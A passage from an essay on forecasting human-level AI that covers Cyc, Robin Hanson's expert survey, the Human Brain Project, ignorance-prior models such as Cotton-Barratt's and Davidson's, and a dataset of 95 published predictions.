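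Cyc was also largely closed to outside scrutiny. OpenCyc, the public version, contained mostly classifications, such as that dogs are mammals, and few of the rules of thumb that were supposed to make Cyc special. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and stopped supporting a fuller version for researchers by the end of 2019. Liu found that most of the public documentation had disappeared around 2015. Cycorp never entered Cyc in a public benchmark. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who sympathized with hand-coded approaches, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, and that it was unclear how much of it concerned common sense at all.

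Cycorp's secrecy also weakens the case against Cyc. Liu concludes that the project failed and that there is no evidence its common sense gave it any commercial advantage, but a secretive company would leave little such evidence even if the advantage existed. Still, Cycorp could have chosen any test it liked, and a convincing public result would have helped it win customers. The lack of such a result is evidence against the stronger claims, such as that Cyc was 95% of the way to learning by itself.

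### Commercial uses and hybrid systems

Cyc was useful to some customers. The drug company Glaxo used it for more than a decade to match the terms that different companies and countries used for the same substances. At the Cleveland Clinic, it translated doctors' questions into database searches. MIT Technology Review gives the example "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is an operation on the sac around the heart). Cyc was meant to find the patients and show the reasoning behind each choice.

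Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's system had needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions had already been written. If accurate, this is the best evidence that general knowledge written once can serve many purposes. But it doesn't show that the clinic needed all 24 million assertions in the knowledge base, or that a conventional program with a good medical dictionary would have done worse.

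Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and Marcus argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* for combining Cyc with language models. A language model produces fluent text that may be false, while Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each premise came from. Cyc could therefore check a model's output, and the model could translate English into Cyc's language and suggest new assertions. The translation is the weak point, because if the model mistranslates a sentence, Cyc will reason from a wrong premise. Cyc also cannot check claims about things its knowledge base doesn't cover.

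Hybrids of this general kind have worked very well where fixed rules can settle whether an answer is right. For example, rule-based checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is close to a modern Eurisko. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions are then changed further. One rule AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to computers recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

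AlphaEvolve's success supports half of Lenat's theory. He thought Eurisko had stalled because it lacked broad knowledge, and a similar method became far more productive once it had a source of such knowledge. But he also thought there was "no way to finesse" the job of encoding that knowledge by hand. In 1995 he argued that statistics could not resolve ambiguities like the one in Bar-Hillel's example of the box and the pen, but language models now usually resolve them.

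### Would machine-written rules change the estimate?

Language models can now write assertions too. In 2025 Yujia Hu and colleagues described GPTKB, a knowledge base of 101 million facts that they extracted from one of OpenAI's smaller models by questioning it repeatedly. That is more than three times Cyc's total, though most are facts about particular people, places and things rather than rules of common sense.

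If a language model could write common-sense rules for one cent each, thirty million would cost $300,000, compared with $200 million for Cyc. The main expense would be checking them, which would take about 270 person-years at one minute per rule. Without checking, a 5% error rate would leave 1.5 million false rules, and a reasoning program can combine a false rule with true ones to reach many more false conclusions. Proof checkers catch such errors in mathematics, but no program can certify a common-sense rule such as "people usually sleep lying down". Another language model could check the rules, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

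Cheap rules would make it affordable to test Lenat's theory at a scale he could never reach. At Cyc's average of seven and a half minutes per assertion, people would have needed about 200,000 person-years to write three billion rules, a hundred times what Lenat's team spent. If a system with that many good rules still did not begin to learn by itself, it would be hard to keep blaming a shortage of rules. If it did begin, researchers would have an estimate of how much knowledge is required. Cheap rules would not make hand-coded AI any easier in the original sense, because the knowledge would come from a learned system that was expensive to train. They also would not solve the problem of finding the relevant rule quickly among billions.

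## Robin Hanson's survey: how much of the distance has been covered

Between 2012 and 2017, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, asked roughly fifteen AI experts how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the whole distance from where it had started to human ability. He usually asked them when he met them at a conference or a private event. Most said 10% or less. By contrast, Lenat said in 2015 that Cyc was 95% of the way to learning by itself.

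### The answers

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson began with his own guess of 5–10% for the probability-based methods he knew best. A few other veterans at the same conference roughly agreed, and he added more answers over the next five years. The research group AI Impacts collected the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which it later updated.

| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Share covered in twenty years | Pace |
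|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | Steady |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | Steady |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Not given |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Henry Kautz, 2016 | Already at or past human level twenty years earlier | Not given |
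| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slowing |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| Early vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slowing |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster in the last two or three years |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given |
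| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | Not given |

Hanson asked people to judge their subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise a field could look successful because it had redefined itself to exclude its hard problems.

Hanson thought this question more reliable than asking for a date. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he explained that people who think about something distant and abstract, such as "AI in general", trust simple theories and forget messy details. Similarly, people are confident that they will have a happy marriage, but much less sure whether their current relationship will survive next week. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one set of problems remembers the obstacles that nobody has overcome. The question also asks only about the past, so the planning fallacy is less likely to distort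 the answer. Hanson added that the past is a guide only while AI stays in a "similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

### From a share to a date

If a subfield covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same speed, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. An answer of 5% implies a total of 400 years, with 380 remaining. Answers of 10% and 20% imply totals of 200 and 100 years, and anything under 1% implies more than 2,000. Hanson concluded in 2012 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

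AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this arithmetic to the answers Hanson collected and to a larger 2016 survey, in which machine-learning researchers estimated how much progress their subfield had made since they entered it. The calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Respondents | Number | Median years to human-level AI, counted from 2020 |
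|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a 2012 answer that 5% of the distance had been covered in 20 years. At that rate the whole distance would take 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020. The 2016 survey's figure of 36 years matches the median answer when its respondents were asked directly for a date, so the form of the question cannot explain the whole gap between the two groups.

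When AI Impacts showed Hanson the difference, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Restricting the 2016 survey in the same way raised its median to 142 years. This supports him somewhat, but the new median is based on eight people and is still well under half of 372.

Veterans may give gloomier answers because they know the obstacles better, but accelerating progress would also make their answers gloomier. Suppose a subfield covers 2% of the distance in one decade and 8% in the next. A researcher who was there for both decades would accurately report 10% in twenty years, which implies another 180 years at that rate. A colleague who arrived for the second decade would just as accurately report 8% in ten years, which implies about 112 more years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating, as did four of the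 nine people in Hanson's sample who gave an opinion on its pace.

### The exponential-growth objection

Straight-line extrapolation can fail badly when progress is exponential. If someone invests $1 at 10% a year, it takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target, only in year 217. Anyone extrapolating in a straight line from that point would expect the whole process to take about 2,174 years, when only 24 more are needed.

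The forecast works if the investor measures progress in tenfold increases instead. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, each taking about 24 years, so someone who calls $10 "a tenth of the way" and multiplies 24 by ten will get the right answer. Extrapolating from Hanson's survey therefore depends on whether a researcher who said 5% was thinking of something like dollars or something like tenfold increases, and Hanson did not ask which they meant.

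The distinction matters because the resources behind AI were growing exponentially. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before the survey. If the last few increases in resources produce most of the visible progress, a field can look 5% finished when it is close to the end.

Hanson gave a partial answer in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, where he described progress in AI as a ladder of logarithmic steps that the field climbs as the world economy doubles. On this view, the survey answers already measure progress in something like tenfold increases, so a straight-line extrapolation is appropriate as long as the growth continues. He also expected AI to lose ground relative to other technologies, because computer hardware was improving more slowly than before. He did not think hiring more researchers would help much. Where economists had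 measured the effect, the rate of progress rose roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so doubling the rate would take four times as many people.

The 372 years in this answer contain 18.6 twenty-year periods. If computing power grew a thousandfold in each, it would end up about 10<sup>56</sup> times as great as at the start, which is implausible. Physical limits would stop the growth long before that, and by any reasonable estimate evolution produced human brains with vastly less computation. Either the growth stops and the extrapolation no longer applies, or human-level AI needs much less computing power than the survey implies.

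The objection is weaker if computing power is not the main obstacle, and for hand-coded AI it may not be. Cyc's cost per assertion hardly changed for twenty years, so a straight line would have described the writing of assertions fairly well for much of the project. But Hanson's forecast also covered learned systems, which do improve with more computing. He applied it to what he called "usual AI", meaning hand-coded algorithms "including statistics".

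### What "distance" means

The experts may not have been measuring the same thing. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a list of conditions, as when making a school timetable with no clashes. Two experts said programs had matched or passed people at this twenty years earlier, while Rossi put the closely related field of constraint reasoning at only 10%. She may have been thinking of harder parts, such as deciding which conditions a timetable should meet. Cardie and Kautz both answered for language, but at the same rate of progress, Cardie's 20% leaves 80 years to go and Kautz's 10% leaves 180. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% might describe how well scientists understand human vision rather than what machines can see.

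The 2016 answers have a similar problem. Answers about machine learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, compared with 44 for answers about a narrower subfield. If the whole field cannot reach human level before its parts do, the first figure should be the larger one.

The sample was also small and informal. Open Philanthropy cited "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a survey group not selected by an objective criterion. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, raised the possibility that Hanson's conversational method encouraged people to agree with him, since their answers matched his own. He also had a reason to prefer long timelines, because his book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by brain emulations, assumes that emulations will arrive before other human-level AI. Most of the people in this history who had something to gain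 from a forecast gained from saying that AI was near. Hanson did publish the answers that fitted his theory badly, including those from fields that had already passed human ability.

Peter McCluskey, in *AGI Timelines* (2016), questioned the use of the median subfield. If subfields are different tasks, such as seeing and talking, human-level AI needs most of them, and the slowest may matter more than the median. But if they are competing techniques, one successful technique can make slow progress in the rest irrelevant. Hanson's list contains both kinds. McCluskey gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing.

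### What happened in the subfields

The table below extends the experts' own rates to 2026 and compares them with what programs can do.

| Subfield | Share covered by 2026 at the old rate | What programs could do by December 2026 | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 33%, from Cardie's answer | Translate, summarize, answer questions and converse fluently | Learned |
| Analogy | About 9% | Solve most letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied | Learned |
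| Vision | 8% | Describe photographs and videos in detail | Learned |
| Robotic grasping | Under 2% | Pick up many unfamiliar objects, but not do general housework reliably | Increasingly learned, alongside hand-written control programs |
| Constraint satisfaction | Already past human ability | Solve some problems with millions of conditions | Mostly hand-coded search |

Nobody can score these forecasts exactly without defining distance, but it is hard to describe today's language models as only a third of the way to human ability. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that by August 2026, models could complete software tasks that take a professional a full day.

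Mitchell had helped build Copycat, a program for puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" In one informal test in the early 2020s, a general language model not built for these puzzles solved nine out of ten. Letter puzzles are a small part of analogy, but an estimate of 5% of the distance in twenty years gave little reason to expect that an unspecialized program would soon solve most of them.

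Vision also improved quickly. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found that 26.7% of its sentences were true and only 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson reasonably called this steady progress on a hard problem. That autumn a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers throughout the field soon adopted similar networks.

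Dollar's low estimate for robotic grasping looks more accurate, though he had also noticed that progress was accelerating. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), wrote in September 2026 that he still unloads the dishwasher but does not expect anyone to need him to prove another theorem.

Hanson could say that neural networks changed the regime, so his condition no longer held. That is a fair defense of the survey as a description of the older methods, whose progress might well have stayed slow. But it makes the forecast much less useful, because nobody in 2012 could have known how long the regime would last. Hanson had also argued that innovation usually consists of many small improvements. Neural networks improved language, vision and analogy within about a decade, which is closer to the large, general advance he had thought unlikely.

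The experience did not change Hanson's mind quickly. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and offered to bet that it would not arrive within thirty years. He had left physics for AI in the 1980s because of exciting demonstrations, and had since seen new ones every decade. He preferred to track AI's share of what the world pays for work, which was tiny and rising very slowly. But a small share can grow fast, so this measure has the same weakness as counting dollars in the investment example. By 2026, some AI companies' revenue was growing many times over each year.

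### Why Hanson expected brain emulation first

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article from 2008, Hanson considered it possible but unlikely that Cyc would soon know enough to start reading by itself. He thought the best chance of human-level AI within a century was to put aside the attempt to understand the mind and copy a brain. This required three things:

- computers fast enough to run the copy
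- scans detailed enough to show every part of every neuron
- models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones

Hanson expected computers and scanners to be good and cheap enough in a few decades if current trends continued. The models might take longer, but researchers had already produced some with modest effort, and he saw no reason the others should be harder.

Brain emulation appeals to forecasters because a brain, unlike common sense, has a countable number of parts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the price of mapping one neuron gives at least a rough price for the whole map. In 2014, Anders Sandberg of Oxford built a forecasting model in which emulation has to wait until computing power, budgets and scanning are all sufficient. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives the model's median date as 2064 and reports Hanson's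 guess that emulation will arrive within a century. It is too early to check either forecast, but a much bolder one has already failed.

### The Human Brain Project

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told the TEDGlobal conference that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said (*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, The Atlantic, 2019). His evidence was the Blue Brain Project, which by the end of 2006 had modeled about 10,000 neurons from a rat's brain, while a human brain has more than eight million times as many.

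In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two large, long-term research programs. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. About 500 scientists worked on it over ten years.

In 2014 the project's leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and the number had reached 800 by the time Science|Business published *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* (2015). An independent review called for changes, and in February 2015 the board replaced the three-person executive committee that Markram belonged to.

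When the project ended in September 2023, it had not simulated a whole human brain. It had produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, models for planning epilepsy surgery, and EBRAINS, a platform of data and tools for other researchers. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits it with establishing "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience". The project could earn that praise for its scientific output even if Markram's forecast failed completely.

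The forecast may have helped to win the money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist, told Nature that the project might not have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". That is one outsider's opinion, and Markram had made his promise four years before the EU award, so he did not invent it for the application. But a contest for a billion euros favors applicants who promise a great deal, even if all of them are sincere.

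The shortage of money does not explain the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts the cost of mapping a neuron's connections at about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the worm mapped in 1986. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Markram did not plan to trace every connection in one person's brain, so his project was never a full test of emulation, but at this price a billion euros would not have come close to paying for one.

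In the same figures, the cost per neuron halved about every five years from 1986 to 2025. At that rate it would reach $1 around 2060, and mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 by 2030, which would require the cost to halve roughly every nine months. Better AI for tracing neurons might achieve this, but the long-term trend gives no reason to expect it.

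Even a complete map would not show how the neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded the individual signals of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and that researchers still could not work out a neuron's function from its structure alone. Hanson was therefore right about which part would be slow. But it is unclear which biological details an emulation needs, such as particular proteins, hormones or the cells around the neurons. Finding out may take new ideas as well as routine work, and we cannot predict when those ideas will come from the price per neuron.

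## Estimating difficulty from the record of failure alone

Hanson's method relies on experts who can judge how much of the distance their field has covered. Other forecasters have tried to do without that judgement. They estimate the chance that the next stretch of work will succeed from how much work people have already done without success.

### Equal odds for every doubling

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014). In the model, spending D units of resources solves a problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. He had in mind problems such as fusion power and machine superintelligence, where nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. Roughly, a problem counts as this uncertain if the forecaster assigns no more than 30% probability to any tenfold range of difficulty.

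The forecaster chooses a lower bound x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and an upper bound y, the most that could plausibly be needed. Every doubling of effort between them gets the same probability. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

This is the number of doublings from x to z, divided by the number from x to y.

Suppose that in 1984 someone thought human-level AI would take between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years to write by hand, and spread their probability evenly over the doublings in that range. There are about 13.3 doublings, so each gets 7.5% of the probability. Each tenfold range gets 25%, which passes Cotton-Barratt's test. Spending 2,000 person-years, roughly what Cyc used, would cover the first 4.3 doublings and have a 33% chance of success.

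When that effort fails, the forecaster rules out those 4.3 doublings and spreads the probability over the nine that remain. The next doubling, from 2,000 to 4,000 person-years, therefore has about an 11% chance of success. It would take forty years with Cyc's average staff of fifty. The chance of success would reach 50% at about 45,000 person-years, which would take the same staff more than 850 years. The average difficulty is higher, about 160,000 person-years, because the largest possible values raise it.

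### If no amount of effort is enough

A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practice a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked. He answered that his model assumes the task is possible. If the task might be impossible, we have to multiply the model's result by the probability that it is possible. Estimates for hand-coded AI need this correction too, since Dreyfus argued that people could not reproduce human thinking by writing rules, however many they wrote.

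Suppose the forecaster began with even odds that no amount of rule-writing would be enough. The first 2,000 person-years were certain to fail if the task is impossible, and had a 67% chance of failing if it is possible. The probability that it is possible therefore falls from 50% to 0.67/(0.67 + 1), or about 40%. The next doubling has a 40% × 11% chance of success, or about 4.5%.

Before any work began, the first doubling above 100 person-years had only a 3.8% chance of success. Failure has made the forecaster more doubtful that the task can be done at all, but slightly more hopeful about the next doubling. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) discuss this counterintuitive effect in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. Someone who has searched nine of a coat's ten pockets for a key has good reason to doubt that the key is in the coat, but the key is more likely to be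 in the tenth pocket than it was to be in the first. However, each doubling takes twice as many person-years as the last, so the chance of success per person-year still falls.

### What the bounds do

The next table keeps x at 100 and the failed effort at 2,000 person-years, and changes only y.

| Upper bound y (person-years) | Chance for the next doubling, if the task is possible | Probability that it is possible, starting from 50% | Overall chance for the next doubling |
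|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43% | 26% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 36% | 6.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 11% | 40% | 4.5% |
| 100,000,000 | 6.4% | 44% | 2.8% |

The record of failure hardly helps in choosing between these rows. The first two fail the 30% test, so they would suit only a forecaster with some evidence about the difficulty. The lower bound, x, matters less. With y at a million, lowering x from 100 to 1 reduces the overall chance from 4.5% to 3.5%, and raising x from 100 to 1,000 increases the chance to 5.3%.

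The model also gives absurd results near its upper bound. If 500,000 person-years of work had failed, it would imply that the next doubling was certain to succeed, provided the task was possible. Cotton-Barratt offers equal odds only as a rough approximation for the middle of the range. He warns that the approximation fails when part of the work is predictable. If writing the rules alone takes 1,000 person-years, no clever idea about how to use them can bring the total below that, and much of the probability may lie just above it.

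### The Pareto version

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) uses a model with no upper bound on the effort needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. It assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project will need more than c times the effort already spent, in total, is c<sup>−α</sup>. The chance of success during the next doubling of effort is then 1 − 2<sup>−α</sup>, which is 50% if α is 1 and 29% if α is 0.5. Unlike in Cotton-Barratt's model, this chance stays the same however many doublings have failed.

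One argument for the Pareto distribution is that a forecaster with no idea of the scale of a problem should not get a different answer by measuring effort in days instead of years. But the forecaster still has to choose α, which matters as much as y does in the other model. An α of about 0.17 gives the same 11% as the example. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to guess an upper bound than a value for α.

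He also points out that a Pareto distribution always leaves some chance of success in the next minute, even when the work is clearly nowhere near finished. Fallenstein and Mennen largely avoided this problem by forecasting an earlier event. MIRI, the research institute that released their work, explains in its notice *New Paper* that they tried to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI required. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway, not when it will take off. They concluded that people should put more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median would suggest.

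### Laplace's rule and the years since 1956

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) considers someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much effort was going into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. It asks what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

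He began with the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

Davidson counted 64 years of failure by 2020, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of sixteen more years of failure was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

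Davidson considered this much too high. Before any failures have been observed, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

He therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. After n years of failure, his usual version gives 1/(N + n) for the next year. His preferred starting value was 1/300, so after 64 years of failure the chance for the next year was 1/364. Over the sixteen years to 2036, the total chance of success is about 4%.

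The 64 failures hardly changed the forecast, because someone who starts at 1/300 expects decades of failure anyway. Davidson concluded that the record so far cannot justify a chance much below 5%. Anyone with a lower estimate must have other evidence or have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many hundreds or thousands of years.

The starting value therefore matters most, and Davidson had little to base it on. He listed eleven major achievements that scientific fields had worked toward, with a median completion time of 75 years, and adjusted for the list containing only successes. He also used data on famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had resolved about one in 170 per year. The conjectures gave him his best data, but he thought them the least relevant to AGI. He called all his arguments for the starting value "fairly weak" and considered anything from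 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

### When to start counting, and what to count

Davidson's forecast also depends on when the failures began. These results all use a starting value of 1/300.

| Start of the count | Reason for choosing it | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.2% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols | 2.3% |
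| 1956 | AI became a research field | 4.2% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 4.8% |

In the first row, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by estimated technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only about 140 modern years, and the chance rose to 3.1%.

The definition of a trial matters more. When Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, instead of a calendar year, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research generally, so each year contained more trials. When he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing used to develop any one AI system, the estimate was 15%.

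He combined the three versions and gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. His final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He took the ends of the range seriously and encouraged readers to enter their own assumptions in an online calculator.

Davidson deliberately left out everything known about what AI systems can do. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%, mostly because eleven years would be left instead of sixteen. Language models improved greatly between 2020 and 2025, but such progress cannot raise his forecast. He meant it only as a starting point, to combine with other evidence.

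A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains Davidson's method, called the method useless because AGI research has no clear first trial with a sensible probability. Davidson agreed that AGI could not have arrived in the first year or two. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances at first, but after about fifty years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, partly because they allowed for the possibility that only one step remained.

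He did not test the method on past forecasts, but he suggested doing so by collecting developments that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking whether the method would have given each development a reasonable probability.

### Failures of one method and sudden changes in effort

All these models require a count of failed effort, and someone has to decide which work to include. If Cyc failed because its logic was unsuitable for common sense, its 2,000 person-years are weak evidence about a project with a different design. Under the assumptions of the first example, and supposing success is possible, another 2,000 person-years of the same kind of work has an 11% chance of succeeding. A new method with the same bounds but no earlier failures to count has a 33% chance in its first 2,000 person-years. The chance for most new projects is probably between these figures, because they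 would share some of Cyc's difficulties.

For AI in general, the mistake could be larger. A forecaster who started in 1956 would have counted decades of disappointing hand-coded programs as evidence against AGI by any method. But those failures were weak evidence about how well neural networks would work with far more data and computing power.

Counting calendar years is unreliable when effort changes suddenly. By the end of 2025, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years. Davidson's formula, with the starting value of 1/170 from his data on conjectures, gives a chance of 1/(170 + 166), or 0.3%, of a proof in 2026. The proof did come that year. One unlikely success does not refute the method, especially since the example is interesting only because the proof came. But the formula gives 2026 the same weight as 1926, even though mathematicians had Claude in 2026.

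Counting effort can handle such a change only if someone can convert the new kind of work into the old unit. Suppose language models wrote a hundred times as many common-sense rules as Cyc's staff did, and each machine-written rule was worth as much as a human one. Total effort would rise from 2,000 to the equivalent of about 200,000 person-years. In the example where y is a million and the initial odds of impossibility are even, the chance of success would be about 30%. It would be far lower if the new rules mostly repeated what Cyc already contained. Cotton-Barratt recognized that resources are not all alike but expected this to make little difference to the results, which seems doubtful when the workers change from people to machines.

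### Deciding whether to pay for another attempt

Cotton-Barratt designed his model to help people choose which problems to work on, and it is better suited to that than to predicting dates. Cyc cost about $200 million, so another 2,000 person-years at the same price would cost that much again. With a 4.5% chance of success, the money is well spent only if hand-coded human-level AI would be worth more than about $4.4 billion to the funder. Raising the upper bound in the table above from 10,000 to 100 million person-years increases this break-even value only from about $1.8 billion to $7.1 billion. So a funder can make a useful calculation even when very unsure of the difficulty, although the assumed 50% chance that the task is impossible is also a guess.

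The funder should count only the benefits that would not have come anyway, which Cotton-Barratt considered the right standard for such decisions. In 1984, those benefits might have been most of the value of human-level AI. Now they are only what a hand-coded system would add to learned ones, such as reasoning that people can inspect.

In a later essay on whole fields of research, Cotton-Barratt argued that each doubling of effort should also bring roughly the same benefit in a field with many separate problems. This holds if the problems vary widely in difficulty, the harder ones are not generally more valuable, and no single discovery outweighs the rest. Expert systems may have been such a field, since companies could automate one narrow job after another. Common sense is different if most of its value depends on one large problem. Years of useful expert systems would then be poor evidence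 that researchers were getting closer to solving that problem.

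## Ninety-five published predictions of human-level AI

Past forecasts of human-level AI might show whose dates deserve trust, even though past failures to build it are a weak guide to when it will arrive. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 statements about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. Many of the statements gave no date. Some, for example, argued that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Ninety-five gave or implied a date for human-level AI, whether hand-coded or built by any other method.

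### Turning a statement into a year

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source was a survey, he took the median answer.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged.

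Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement because they can mean a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the data, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as predictions fifty years apart under these rules, though the speakers probably meant about the same thing.

The median predicted date was 2030, but predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven were for after 2100. Many of the predictions must therefore be wrong by decades, no matter when human-level AI arrives.

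### Always twenty years away

According to an old stereotype, AI is always about twenty years away, and Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their spread looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from non-expert ones and from past failures.

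The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the data did not record who was an expert, and that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each forecaster reached a date. The 62 "expert" predictions were those that relied on expert judgement without giving further reasons, and the 33 "non-expert" predictions included some by AI researchers who had given reasons. I. J. Good was in both groups, and Brad Darrach, a Life journalist, counted as an expert.

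Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong worked out new figures for four groups. AGI researchers here are people who work specifically on AGI.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The last group had only about nine people, so 13% probably means one person. The data therefore can't show whether non-experts share the twenty-year habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still quotes the original finding without mentioning the error.

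Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that there was still good reason to distrust experts' dates, because experts disagree widely and many have already been wrong. But the resemblance between failed and newer predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed predictions had to be fairly short-range. A similar spread also does not prove equal accuracy. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960 was wrong by 1980, but the same prediction made in 2010 was for 2030 and may turn out to be nearly right.

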